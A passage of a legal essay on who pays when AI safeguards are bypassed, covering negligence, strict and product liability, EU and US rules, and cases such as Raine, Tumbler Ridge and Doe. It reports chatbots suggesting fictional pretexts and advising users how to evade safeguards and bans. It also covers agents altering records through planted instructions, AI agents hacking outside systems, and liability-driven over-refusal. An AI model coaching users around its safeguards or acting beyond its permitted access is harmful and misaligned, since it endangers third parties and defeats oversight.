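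Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that negligence law falls short because courts consider too few of a defendant's choices. In Weil's example, an SUV driver hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built such a capable model at all.

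In the worked example about reasonable care, one attack a year still succeeds after the developer installs the classifier. At $100 million per harmful event, that attack causes an average loss of $5 million a year. Victims bear that loss in a negligence system. Strict liability shifts it to the developer, who then has a reason to look for better safeguards that are not yet standard.

Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *28* (2024), Weil said current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk would be $2 billion.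 Divided among the victims, that would give each an extra $20 million. Weil concedes that American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and dislike awards that far exceed the actual loss.

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) compares AI to nuclear power, another technology whose creators admitted that they didn't fully understand its dangers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy insurance, and if an accident uses up that coverage, all operators contribute to a second fund, up to a limit. After an extraordinary accident, victims have to prove only that they suffered damage and that the accident caused it. Henson proposes a similar scheme for AI, but would limit strict liability to some uses and to injuries to people, land or personal property. Weil rejects the nuclear model because it caps what companies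 pay and leaves the public with the worst risks.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage (summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. V has the same problem, but one patient's injury would not meet the bill's threshold unless the attack belonged to a much larger series or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

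### Is a chatbot abnormally dangerous?

American courts often decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors from the Second Restatement:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers

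The third factor favours V most, because developers say that no safeguard stops every jailbreak. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes this argument about hacking, after OpenAI models broke into outside systems during tests. Porcaro admits that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, not stolen data. V would not have that problem, since the attack on the clinic led to a bodily injury.

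The fourth factor is a serious obstacle because chatbots are in everyday use, and under the Third Restatement an activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous. Henson would drop this factor and the one about place for AI. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Courts have not applied it to gun sellers, for example, because the danger comes from misuse of the gun. A developer that runs the chatbot does more than sell it, but V would still be asking a court to extend the doctrine a long way, whereas a legislature could enact the rule directly.

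### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks hardly any court would accept the results of a general rule of strict liability for misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, or makes bulk e-mail so much more efficient that a criminal can send malicious software to far more people. In both cases the model made the crime possible, but it seems wrong to make the developer pay merely for releasing a good tutor or e-mail tool.

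These examples are a strong argument against holding developers liable for every misuse. They are less convincing against a rule limited to output the developer meant to block, such as the code in V's case. But under that narrower rule, a developer could avoid liability by not trying to block anything.

Weil and Henson want strict liability only for especially dangerous AI, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which models are dangerous enough. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself might qualify. A model that finds flaws in sophisticated software, or only in simple software, is harder to classify because defenders need the same skill. These models differ in how risky they are, and he thinks negligence deals with such differences more openly.

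His main objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits their models create. A model that helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis may save a life, but the developer earns only its usual fee. If the developer had to pay for every wrong diagnosis, however reasonable, it might make the model refuse medical questions.

The classifier example shows how this could happen. If mistaken refusals cost honest users $12 million a year, Hand's formula doesn't require the classifier, because the total cost of $17 million exceeds the $15 million in damages it would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would compare those damages only with the classifier's $5 million price and its own lost profit. It would install the classifier unless the refusals reduced its profit by more than $10 million, and its customers would bear the rest of the cost of the refusals.

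Weil answers that governments should reward useful AI with grants, tax credits and prizes instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't affect what a model refuses. A developer could receive billions and still gain by blocking any piece of code that someone might misuse. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and it is hard to imagine a government running one.

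That reply is persuasive about over-refusal, but it doesn't explain why V should bear the losses from a service that benefits other people. One can accept Ramakrishnan's conclusion about incentives and still think V deserves compensation, perhaps from a public fund. He sees a case for such a fund but doubts it should depend on a lawsuit or cover only injuries caused by AI.

### Developers that could not pay

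Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can work better than strict liability when the possible harm exceeds everything a developer owns. He imagines a company worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and is choosing between three safety programmes. The table adds the expected losses. Under strict liability, the company can lose at most its $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total under strict liability | Society's total |
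|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

A company that minimises its own total cost chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Suppose a negligence court would excuse a company with the advanced programme but not one with the basic programme. The company would then choose the advanced programme, because it costs $50 million with no further liability, while the basic programme costs $60 million.

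Neither rule would lead the company to adopt the comprehensive programme. Even if a court demanded it, the company would rather risk $60 million than spend $200 million. Ramakrishnan's figures therefore give only limited support for negligence over strict liability. They more strongly support his other conclusion, that governments need to regulate the largest risks in advance. This argument doesn't apply to an injury the size of V's, which a large developer could easily pay for.

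### Can releasing a model be careless in itself?

Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence courts never question the decision to engage in an activity. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly find a developer negligent for releasing a model despite a large risk that the developer couldn't reduce. But V would have to show that the model's dangers outweighed its considerable benefits, which is much harder than showing that the developer should have bought a classifier.

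They also disagree about proof. If V shows that the developer tested too little, V must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will often be impossible because nobody can trace how a model reached its output. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeal court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. V could use this reasoning if the developer had ignored its own monitoring system, but would still have to prove carelessness first.

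### Should makers of base models be exempt?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in June 2024 that liability should attach to applications designed for particular customers and not to the underlying models. Makers of general-purpose technology can't foresee everything that others will build with it, and the builder of an application knows much more about its users.

Ramakrishnan rejects a complete exemption but leaves open how far liability for misuse should extend. He says that judges may need to limit the duty of care or dismiss many negligence claims early. He would not hold a developer liable when a university carelessly retrains the developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

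Another reply is that courts can hold the maker of a component liable if the component itself is defective, even when another company built the finished product (Sharkey, 2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). Ng's distinction would also give little protection to a developer that runs its own chatbot, because the chatbot is an application. The distinction matters more in the planted instruction case, where a software firm built the agent, and in the altered weights case.

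### Is a jailbroken output a malfunction?

Ramakrishnan wants to make negligence easier to prove when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as when a chatbot encourages a user's suicide. A jury could then find the developer careless without expert testimony or further evidence of what it did wrong. The idea builds on res ipsa loquitur, an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that normally happens only when somebody has been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

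He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. The model might do something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or it might violate a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. He also thinks the inference would help claimants who can't find an expert, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access.

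A jailbroken output fits these definitions awkwardly. A programmer who knowingly wrote code for an attack on a clinic would probably be an accomplice, so the chatbot's conduct might meet the first definition. Under the second, people may reasonably expect a chatbot not to help with such an attack when somebody merely rewords the request, but they can hardly expect it to withstand weeks of expert effort when no developer has built one that can.

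The reason for the inference gives a better answer than either definition. A malfunction is useful evidence only if it happens much more often to careless developers than to careful ones. Suppose that the rephrased request works on 80% of careless developers' chatbots and 5% of careful developers' chatbots. If a jury starts by thinking that carelessness and care are equally likely, the attack's success raises the probability of carelessness to

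0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 94%.

If a long automated search works on every careless developer's chatbot and on 90% of careful developers' chatbots, its success raises the probability that the developer was careless only from 50% to about 53%. V should therefore get an inference of carelessness when the attacker used a public technique, but not when the technique was new and took weeks to find.

The case of the planted instruction is less clear. An agent that changes patients' records while comparing prices has obviously gone wrong, and the administrator did nothing to cause it. But all language models are vulnerable to planted instructions, so the incident is stronger evidence of fault by the firm that gave the agent access to the records than by the developer.

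### What makes a product defective?

The other basis for strict liability is a product defect. According to Sharkey, this kind of liability developed in response to mass production, when buyers could no longer judge how a factory worked. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a hairline crack in a bottle. A jailbreak rarely involves one, because every copy of the model has the same weights. V would have to allege either inadequate warnings or a design defect, which means that the whole product line is unreasonably dangerous.

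Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most American courts now use some form of the risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The Third Restatement on products also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, though many states haven't adopted that requirement.

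The first test fits a jailbreak awkwardly because the user was the attacker, who got what they wanted, and V wasn't a consumer of the chatbot. A court would have to consider what the public expects instead. The risk-utility test fits better, but V would still be comparing the cost of a missing safeguard with the harm it would have prevented, much as in negligence. Although lawyers call this strict liability, it would rarely help V against a developer that had installed every worthwhile safeguard.

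American courts also haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. Sharkey thinks AI should count as a product because it can cause harm on such a large scale. Ramakrishnan is more doubtful, partly because product liability covers only products that somebody sells or distributes commercially. Unlike negligence, product liability wouldn't cover a model stolen from a badly secured server, and it almost certainly wouldn't cover one whose weights the developer published without a commercial motive.

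### When somebody removes the safeguard

Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse. A screwdriver, for example, should be strong enough to open a tin of paint. New York law treats deliberate alteration differently. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (Chief Judge Cooke, 1980), a plastic moulding machine had a safety gate that kept the operator's hands out while the machine was running. A factory cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate to mould beads onto a continuous cord. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old employee, got his hand through the hole and was severely injured.

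The manufacturer had seen the same hole in the factory's other machines and had refused to redesign the gate. The jury found the manufacturer 40% responsible, but New York's highest court dismissed the claim. The majority called foreseeability "inapposite" when someone deliberately bypasses a safety feature, and held that the manufacturer's duty was to supply a machine that was safe when sold. Judge Fuchsberg dissented, comparing the sale to handing a loaded gun to a child and pointing out that one adequate fix would have cost only $200 on a $28,000 machine.

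In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a case about poisoned Tylenol capsules, a federal court applying New York law took a similar view of criminal tampering. The two decisions give a developer a strong defence when an attacker has altered its model's weights, because the refusals worked when the developer published the model and the attacker deliberately removed them.

Later New York cases limit that defence. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a safety feature even if it isn't liable for the design. This duty to warn gives V little help, because a warning would not have deterred the attacker.

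A second limit concerns badly designed safety features. *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014) involved a machine for digging post holes. Its plastic shield kept breaking when it touched the ground, so the owner took it off. A 16-year-old girl later lost an arm when the machine caught her jacket. The manufacturers knew that the shield sometimes hit the ground but had never tested how many times it could do so before breaking. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million. In a passage reproduced in the New York Appellate Digest, the judges explained that removing a safety feature does not automatically defeat a claim that its design was defective from the start.

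V could compare the shield to refusal training that six small updates can undo. The comparison is imperfect because the shield broke during ordinary work, whereas normal use does not remove a model's refusals. V would need to show that a more durable design was available, and researchers have had limited success in making refusals survive hostile retraining.

V's most promising argument is an exception in the New York case *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*. A manufacturer can't use the alteration as a defense if it purposely made the product to "permit or encourage its use" without the safety feature. Publishing weights so that others can adapt them may not meet this test, since most adaptations are harmless. The exception would fit much better if the developer also supplied instructions for removing refusals or a version without them.

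Sharkey would go further, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that the makers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, a developer might have to act when it learns that people are retraining its image generator to produce abusive images. But *DeVries* was a maritime case about equipment that needed the added parts to work, and a language model doesn't need its refusals removed to work.

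For catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer liable for foreseeable harm from altered copies of its model for five years after it releases the weights. Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability could perversely encourage developers to publish their weights. When weights are public, victims of an attack find it harder to prove which model the attacker used, because there are no logs. Under a negligence rule, publishing the weights could itself count as carelessness.

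### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses that deadline, V generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company and must rely on that country's existing law.

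The Directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity, which could matter a great deal for models with published weights. It also excludes mere information, so a developer might argue that the attack code is only information. V would answer that the defective product is the chatbot that wrote the code.

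A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. This standard resembles the consumer expectations test, but it covers the public's expectations and not just the buyer's, which helps V. V can sue without proving carelessness but must still prove a defect, and a court could decide that nobody is entitled to expect a jailbreak-proof chatbot.

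The rule on timing is much better for V than the one in *Robinson*. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a safety update, while the product is still under its control. A developer that hosts a chatbot and leaves a newly published jailbreak unblocked could therefore be liable even though the chatbot was safe at launch. If someone outside the developer's control substantially modifies a model and puts it on the market, that person takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modification. An attacker who keeps the altered copy private has not put it on the market, so V would still have to show that the original was defective.

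Claimants also get help with evidence. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use. This rule is close to Ramakrishnan's proposal and raises the same doubt about whether an attack can reveal a malfunction. A court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

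Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the injury. The Directive's introductory notes give the example of an outsider who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A developer with a defective chatbot therefore could not reduce V's compensation by blaming the attacker. The dispute would shift to how much resistance to attack people are entitled to expect, because Article 13 does not make every successful attack proof of a defect.

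### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, present other defences and argue that somebody else was at fault. The law therefore makes little difference to most jailbreak claims, because the developer blames the attacker. It matters more in the case of the planted instruction, where the software firm might otherwise argue that the agent changed the records on its own.

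SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would go further. It would make a developer liable when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, but only if neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would therefore not be liable under the bill when an attacker jailbreaks a chatbot to get attack code, because the attacker intended that result. The bill might also not cover the developer in the case of the planted instruction, because the firm that built the agent should have known about prompt injection.

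In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that state courts and legislatures lack the expertise to set such rules, and that fifty different versions would burden small companies most. Weil replies that strict liability doesn't require companies to follow different safety procedures in each state. That is true of a pure strict liability rule, but companies would still have to work out which models, harms and defendants each state covered.

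A federal law could reduce the variation. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court on product liability principles. It was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan discussed it in 2026, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

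## What have the first lawsuits settled?

People have sued AI developers over suicides, shootings, stalking and faked images, but by early December 2026 no jury had decided whether a developer must pay for harm that followed a bypassed safeguard. Most of what is public about these cases comes from one side's court papers or from journalists. The claimant still has to prove the allegations in a complaint, and a judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that the claimant could win if the allegations are true.

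### Adam Raine and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and strict product liability. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), alleges a defective design and a failure to warn.

In its November answer, OpenAI blamed misuse, in effect arguing that Raine had jailbroken the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company said he had broken its terms of use and intentionally worked around its safety filters, repeatedly disguising his intentions to get past the warnings. It also said the model had referred him to sources of help more than 100 times.

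His parents, by contrast, allege that ChatGPT suggested the fictional pretext. In their account, when he asked about suicide, ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and added that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he then asked something more specific, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was "building a character", and ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and answered the question.

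If the full transcripts confirm this sequence, they weaken the argument for an external cause. Raine supplied the false explanation, but the model's earlier output had already indicated which explanation would work. The bypass took one readable sentence and no searching, which suggests an internal cause by the signs discussed earlier. OpenAI could reply that novelists have good reasons to ask about dark subjects, and that an offer to help with fiction isn't an invitation to lie.

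OpenAI also says the complaint quotes the chats selectively. It said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. In December 2025, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The parents accept that ChatGPT sometimes gave their son crisis resources, though they call these perfunctory. ChatGPT could have referred him to help 100 times and still answered his questions. The two sides disagree about whether a referral is an adequate safeguard when a harmful answer follows it.

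The parents' allegations about monitoring are harder to answer with a misuse defence. They say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also say that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet OpenAI never ended a conversation. Telling the model that a message was about a fictional character might explain one lapse, but hardly a failure to act on months of warnings. According to the complaint, the last image he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, which would be an error the classifier made without being tricked.

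The parents also argue in their complaint that OpenAI could have had ChatGPT refuse and stop the conversation, as it already did when users requested copyrighted text. A court applying Hand's formula would still have to consider the burden of this precaution, because cutting off a distressed person might leave them with less help.

The parents also challenge GPT-4o's written guidelines, alleging that OpenAI told the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended. This looks like the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues identified, except that here the conflict would be in the developer's own rules.

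The complaint also cites OpenAI's later tests, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5% on self-harm instructions in longer conversations. It had scored 100% when testers sent one prompt at a time. The parents argue that OpenAI had checked the model's safety under unrealistic conditions. If they are right, the developer can't rely on the perfect score as evidence of reasonable care, because long conversations were a normal use of the product.

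Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and a teenager giving a chatbot a false reason is easy to foresee. OpenAI's terms of use would also be a weaker defense against V's claim, because V never agreed to any terms and can't be blamed for how an attacker behaved, whereas Raine had used the service himself.

### The shooting at Florida State University

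In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

As reported, Joshi's case doesn't depend on a jailbreak. In her complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, she argues that the accused man's questions "cumulatively" gave reason to fear he was planning to hurt people, possibly at the university he attended. In an Associated Press report carried by PBS, an OpenAI spokesman said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged any crime.

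This is an argument about uplift. If it is right, Joshi will struggle to show that better refusals would have prevented the shooting. Her point about the pattern of questions partly avoids this problem because it concerns what OpenAI could have noticed, not only what it told him. But she would then have to show that noticing would have changed the outcome, for instance because OpenAI would have called the police in time.

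In September OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss one of the Florida suits. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Foreseeability again depends on how precisely a court describes the danger. OpenAI could foresee that some users would ask for help with violence, though plainly not this particular shooting.

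OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's reply in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. If the court accepted the defence, it might never need to decide how good the safeguards should have been.

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had advised the accused man, a step Fortune (2026) called rare. The state also brought a separate consumer-protection suit against OpenAI, which a federal judge sent back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026). That ruling decided which court should hear the claims, not whether they were right.

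### Tumbler Ridge and the banned account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Mother Jones (2026) reports that eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's descriptions of gun violence, and employees debated whether to tell the police. Managers decided that the case didn't meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned her account, but she opened another one.

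The families' central complaint is that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police. OpenAI detected the user, at least the first time, and banned them, but they signed up again. A company can make bans harder to evade by checking identity, though this gives its other users somewhat less privacy. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police, but his apology doesn't settle whether the law required it to.

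The litigation grew in September. The Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that witnesses had filed 30 new suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation. The province itself sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, according to the Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026).

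Later that month a Mother Jones article said that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get past its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the chatbot reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban. Mark Follman, who wrote the Mother Jones article, quotes one of the chatbot's messages as "You can still be twisted" in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026).

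These reports need checking against the logs. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) pointed out that the September article didn't describe its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that Follman was still waiting for OpenAI to answer his questions. If the reports are accurate, they are stronger evidence of an internal cause than the exchange in *Raine*, because explaining how to avoid a safeguard is unambiguous, unlike offering to help with a story.

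OpenAI has made two arguments for ending the American suits. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the suits concern the province's law and public services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it claimed that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The second argument would carry little weight in a Canadian court.

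The latest ruling concerns evidence. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no compelling reason to seal all of the logs. She also held that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of users' messages, applied to ChatGPT.

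The order helps claimants, who depend on the developer's records, but it does not address who is liable. The logs may show whether Van Rootselaar or ChatGPT introduced the fictional framing, and whether it changed what the model would write.

### The stalker whose account OpenAI restored

In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman says her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to stalk her. She alleges that the chatbot encouraged his delusions, told him he was exceptionally sane, and wrote clinical-looking reports about her, which he circulated to humiliate her.

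According to Doe, an automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account. A human reviewer then decided this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account within two days. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI. She says it called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act, but did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The court found him unfit to stand trial.

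Doe doesn't have the man's chat logs, so her account relies on the reports he sent, his descriptions of the conversations, and emails to OpenAI that he copied to her. The records could show that the reviewer had a reasonable explanation for the flag, since classifiers make mistakes. But if her account is right, this safeguard stopped the man, and he got past it only because the developer switched it off.

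Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. It fits a hosted chatbot fairly well, because the company knows something about the user and can cut off access at any time. OpenAI might reply that a chatbot is not dangerous in the way a car is. Doe would answer that OpenAI's own system had associated this user with mass-casualty weapons.

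Doe's claim also differs from the Tumbler Ridge suits because OpenAI knew whom the user was targeting, at least after she reported him. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient, so a judge could refuse to extend it to a software company, particularly if that would mean reporting many harmless people who write violent fiction. Extending it is easier to justify in Doe's case, since protecting her might have required only closing one account or answering her complaint.

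### Grok's images of Ashley St. Clair

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued Elon Musk's company xAI in January 2026. She alleges that people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of her without her consent, and that this continued after she objected. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her claim there.

On her account, users got the images from Grok just by asking, without having to trick it. Their conduct is therefore hard to describe as an attack that broke the developer's safeguards, although they were obviously at fault too. Her objection also matters for foreseeability, because a company that has already received a complaint about images of a particular victim can't claim that the next image was unforeseeable.

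The product supplied the image itself, so the parties don't dispute whether the users could have found the same information in a library. V would be in a similar position if the attacker's code came directly from the model. xAI might still argue that other software could have made the same image, but each new image was an additional injury.

### Character.AI and the question of free speech

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies produced the most useful early ruling. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide in 2024 after an intense relationship with one of the company's chatbots. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that the companies behind the product had designed chatbots to blur the line between human and machine and to keep children online. She argued that the product had worked on her son as its makers intended, not that he had defeated a safeguard.

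In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

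The ruling helps the claimants in the OpenAI cases, but other judges don't have to follow it. Conway left open whether she would take a different view of free speech once she had more evidence. The case then settled, so there will be no trial, and no appeal that might have given courts clearer guidance. A settlement isn't an admission of liability, because a defendant may settle to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial.

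Her distinction between design and ideas would matter in V's case. V could challenge the lack of monitoring or the failure to block a known technique, which are both parts of the design. A developer would reply that the claim is really about the text the model wrote. V has a good answer if the output is a working program that corrupts medication records, since the injury comes from running the code and not from persuading anybody.

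### The Hugging Face breach and the state lawsuits

In November 2026, California sued over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's own AI agents caused the harm, with no outside attacker directing them. California argues that the harm was foreseeable.

OpenAI therefore has no jailbreaker to blame and can't use the misuse defence it raised against the Raines. If AB 316 applies to the claims, OpenAI also couldn't defend itself by saying that the agents acted autonomously. The argument has to be about what OpenAI should have expected of its agents and how well it contained them. If California wins on foreseeability, V could use the decision to show that developers should expect capable models to break into computers. But V would still have to address the attacker's part in the harm.

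An earlier private suit concerned attacks by OpenAI's agents. In September, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on that suit and on Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They cite guardrails that are easy to get round, and Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

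In these suits, a state can argue that the company misled the public about how strong its safeguards were. The state generally doesn't have to prove that a jailbreak hurt a particular person, whereas V must show that a weak safeguard led to a particular injury. A developer that openly admits its safeguards can fail would be better able to defend against a state's claim, but V could use the same admission as evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

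### Deceived, asked or led on

The misuse defence makes most sense when the user deceived the model. If the user simply asked, the developer can argue only that the answer was harmless or freely available, or that it owed the victim no duty. If the chatbot led the user on, the chatbot's behaviour is part of the alleged cause. The table sorts the cases using the allegations and reports so far, and new evidence may change where a case belongs.

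| Case | The user's part | Safeguard in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Deceived the model, but allegedly with an excuse it had suggested | Refusals and monitoring |
| Florida State | Merely asked | Recognising a dangerous pattern of questions |
| Tumbler Ridge | Evaded a ban, and reportedly received advice on how to deceive the model | The ban and the decision not to call the police |
| *Doe* | Led on by the chatbot, allegedly | A suspension that OpenAI reversed |
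| *St. Clair* | Merely asked, on her account | Limits on making images of real people |
| *Garcia* | Led on by the chatbot, allegedly | Protection of minors |
| Hugging Face | No outside user directed the attack | OpenAI's control over its own agents |

The categories can overlap within a single conversation. A user may begin by asking, learn from the chatbot which excuse works, and then use it. OpenAI would emphasise that the user gave the excuse, and the claimant that the chatbot supplied it. A court should read the conversation from the beginning, because the order of the messages is more informative than a label such as "misuse".

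Nobody in these cases seems to have needed weeks of searching or specialist skill. Of the four test cases, the rephrased request is the closest match, and some claimants allege something even simpler. Sophisticated attacks may also cause harm without leading to lawsuits, because the victim of a skilled hacker may never learn that the hacker used AI. Families who find a chat history on a relative's device, by contrast, can identify the developer and quote the model's answers.

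### Questions for later courts

No court has decided whether a false statement of purpose still counts as misuse when the chatbot suggested it. *Raine* could settle this for many claimants at once, or at least influence other cases. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the Raines, has filed a dozen earlier suits against OpenAI with other lawyers, and California has grouped many of them into a single proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group expects four more suits, filed in October, to join that proceeding.

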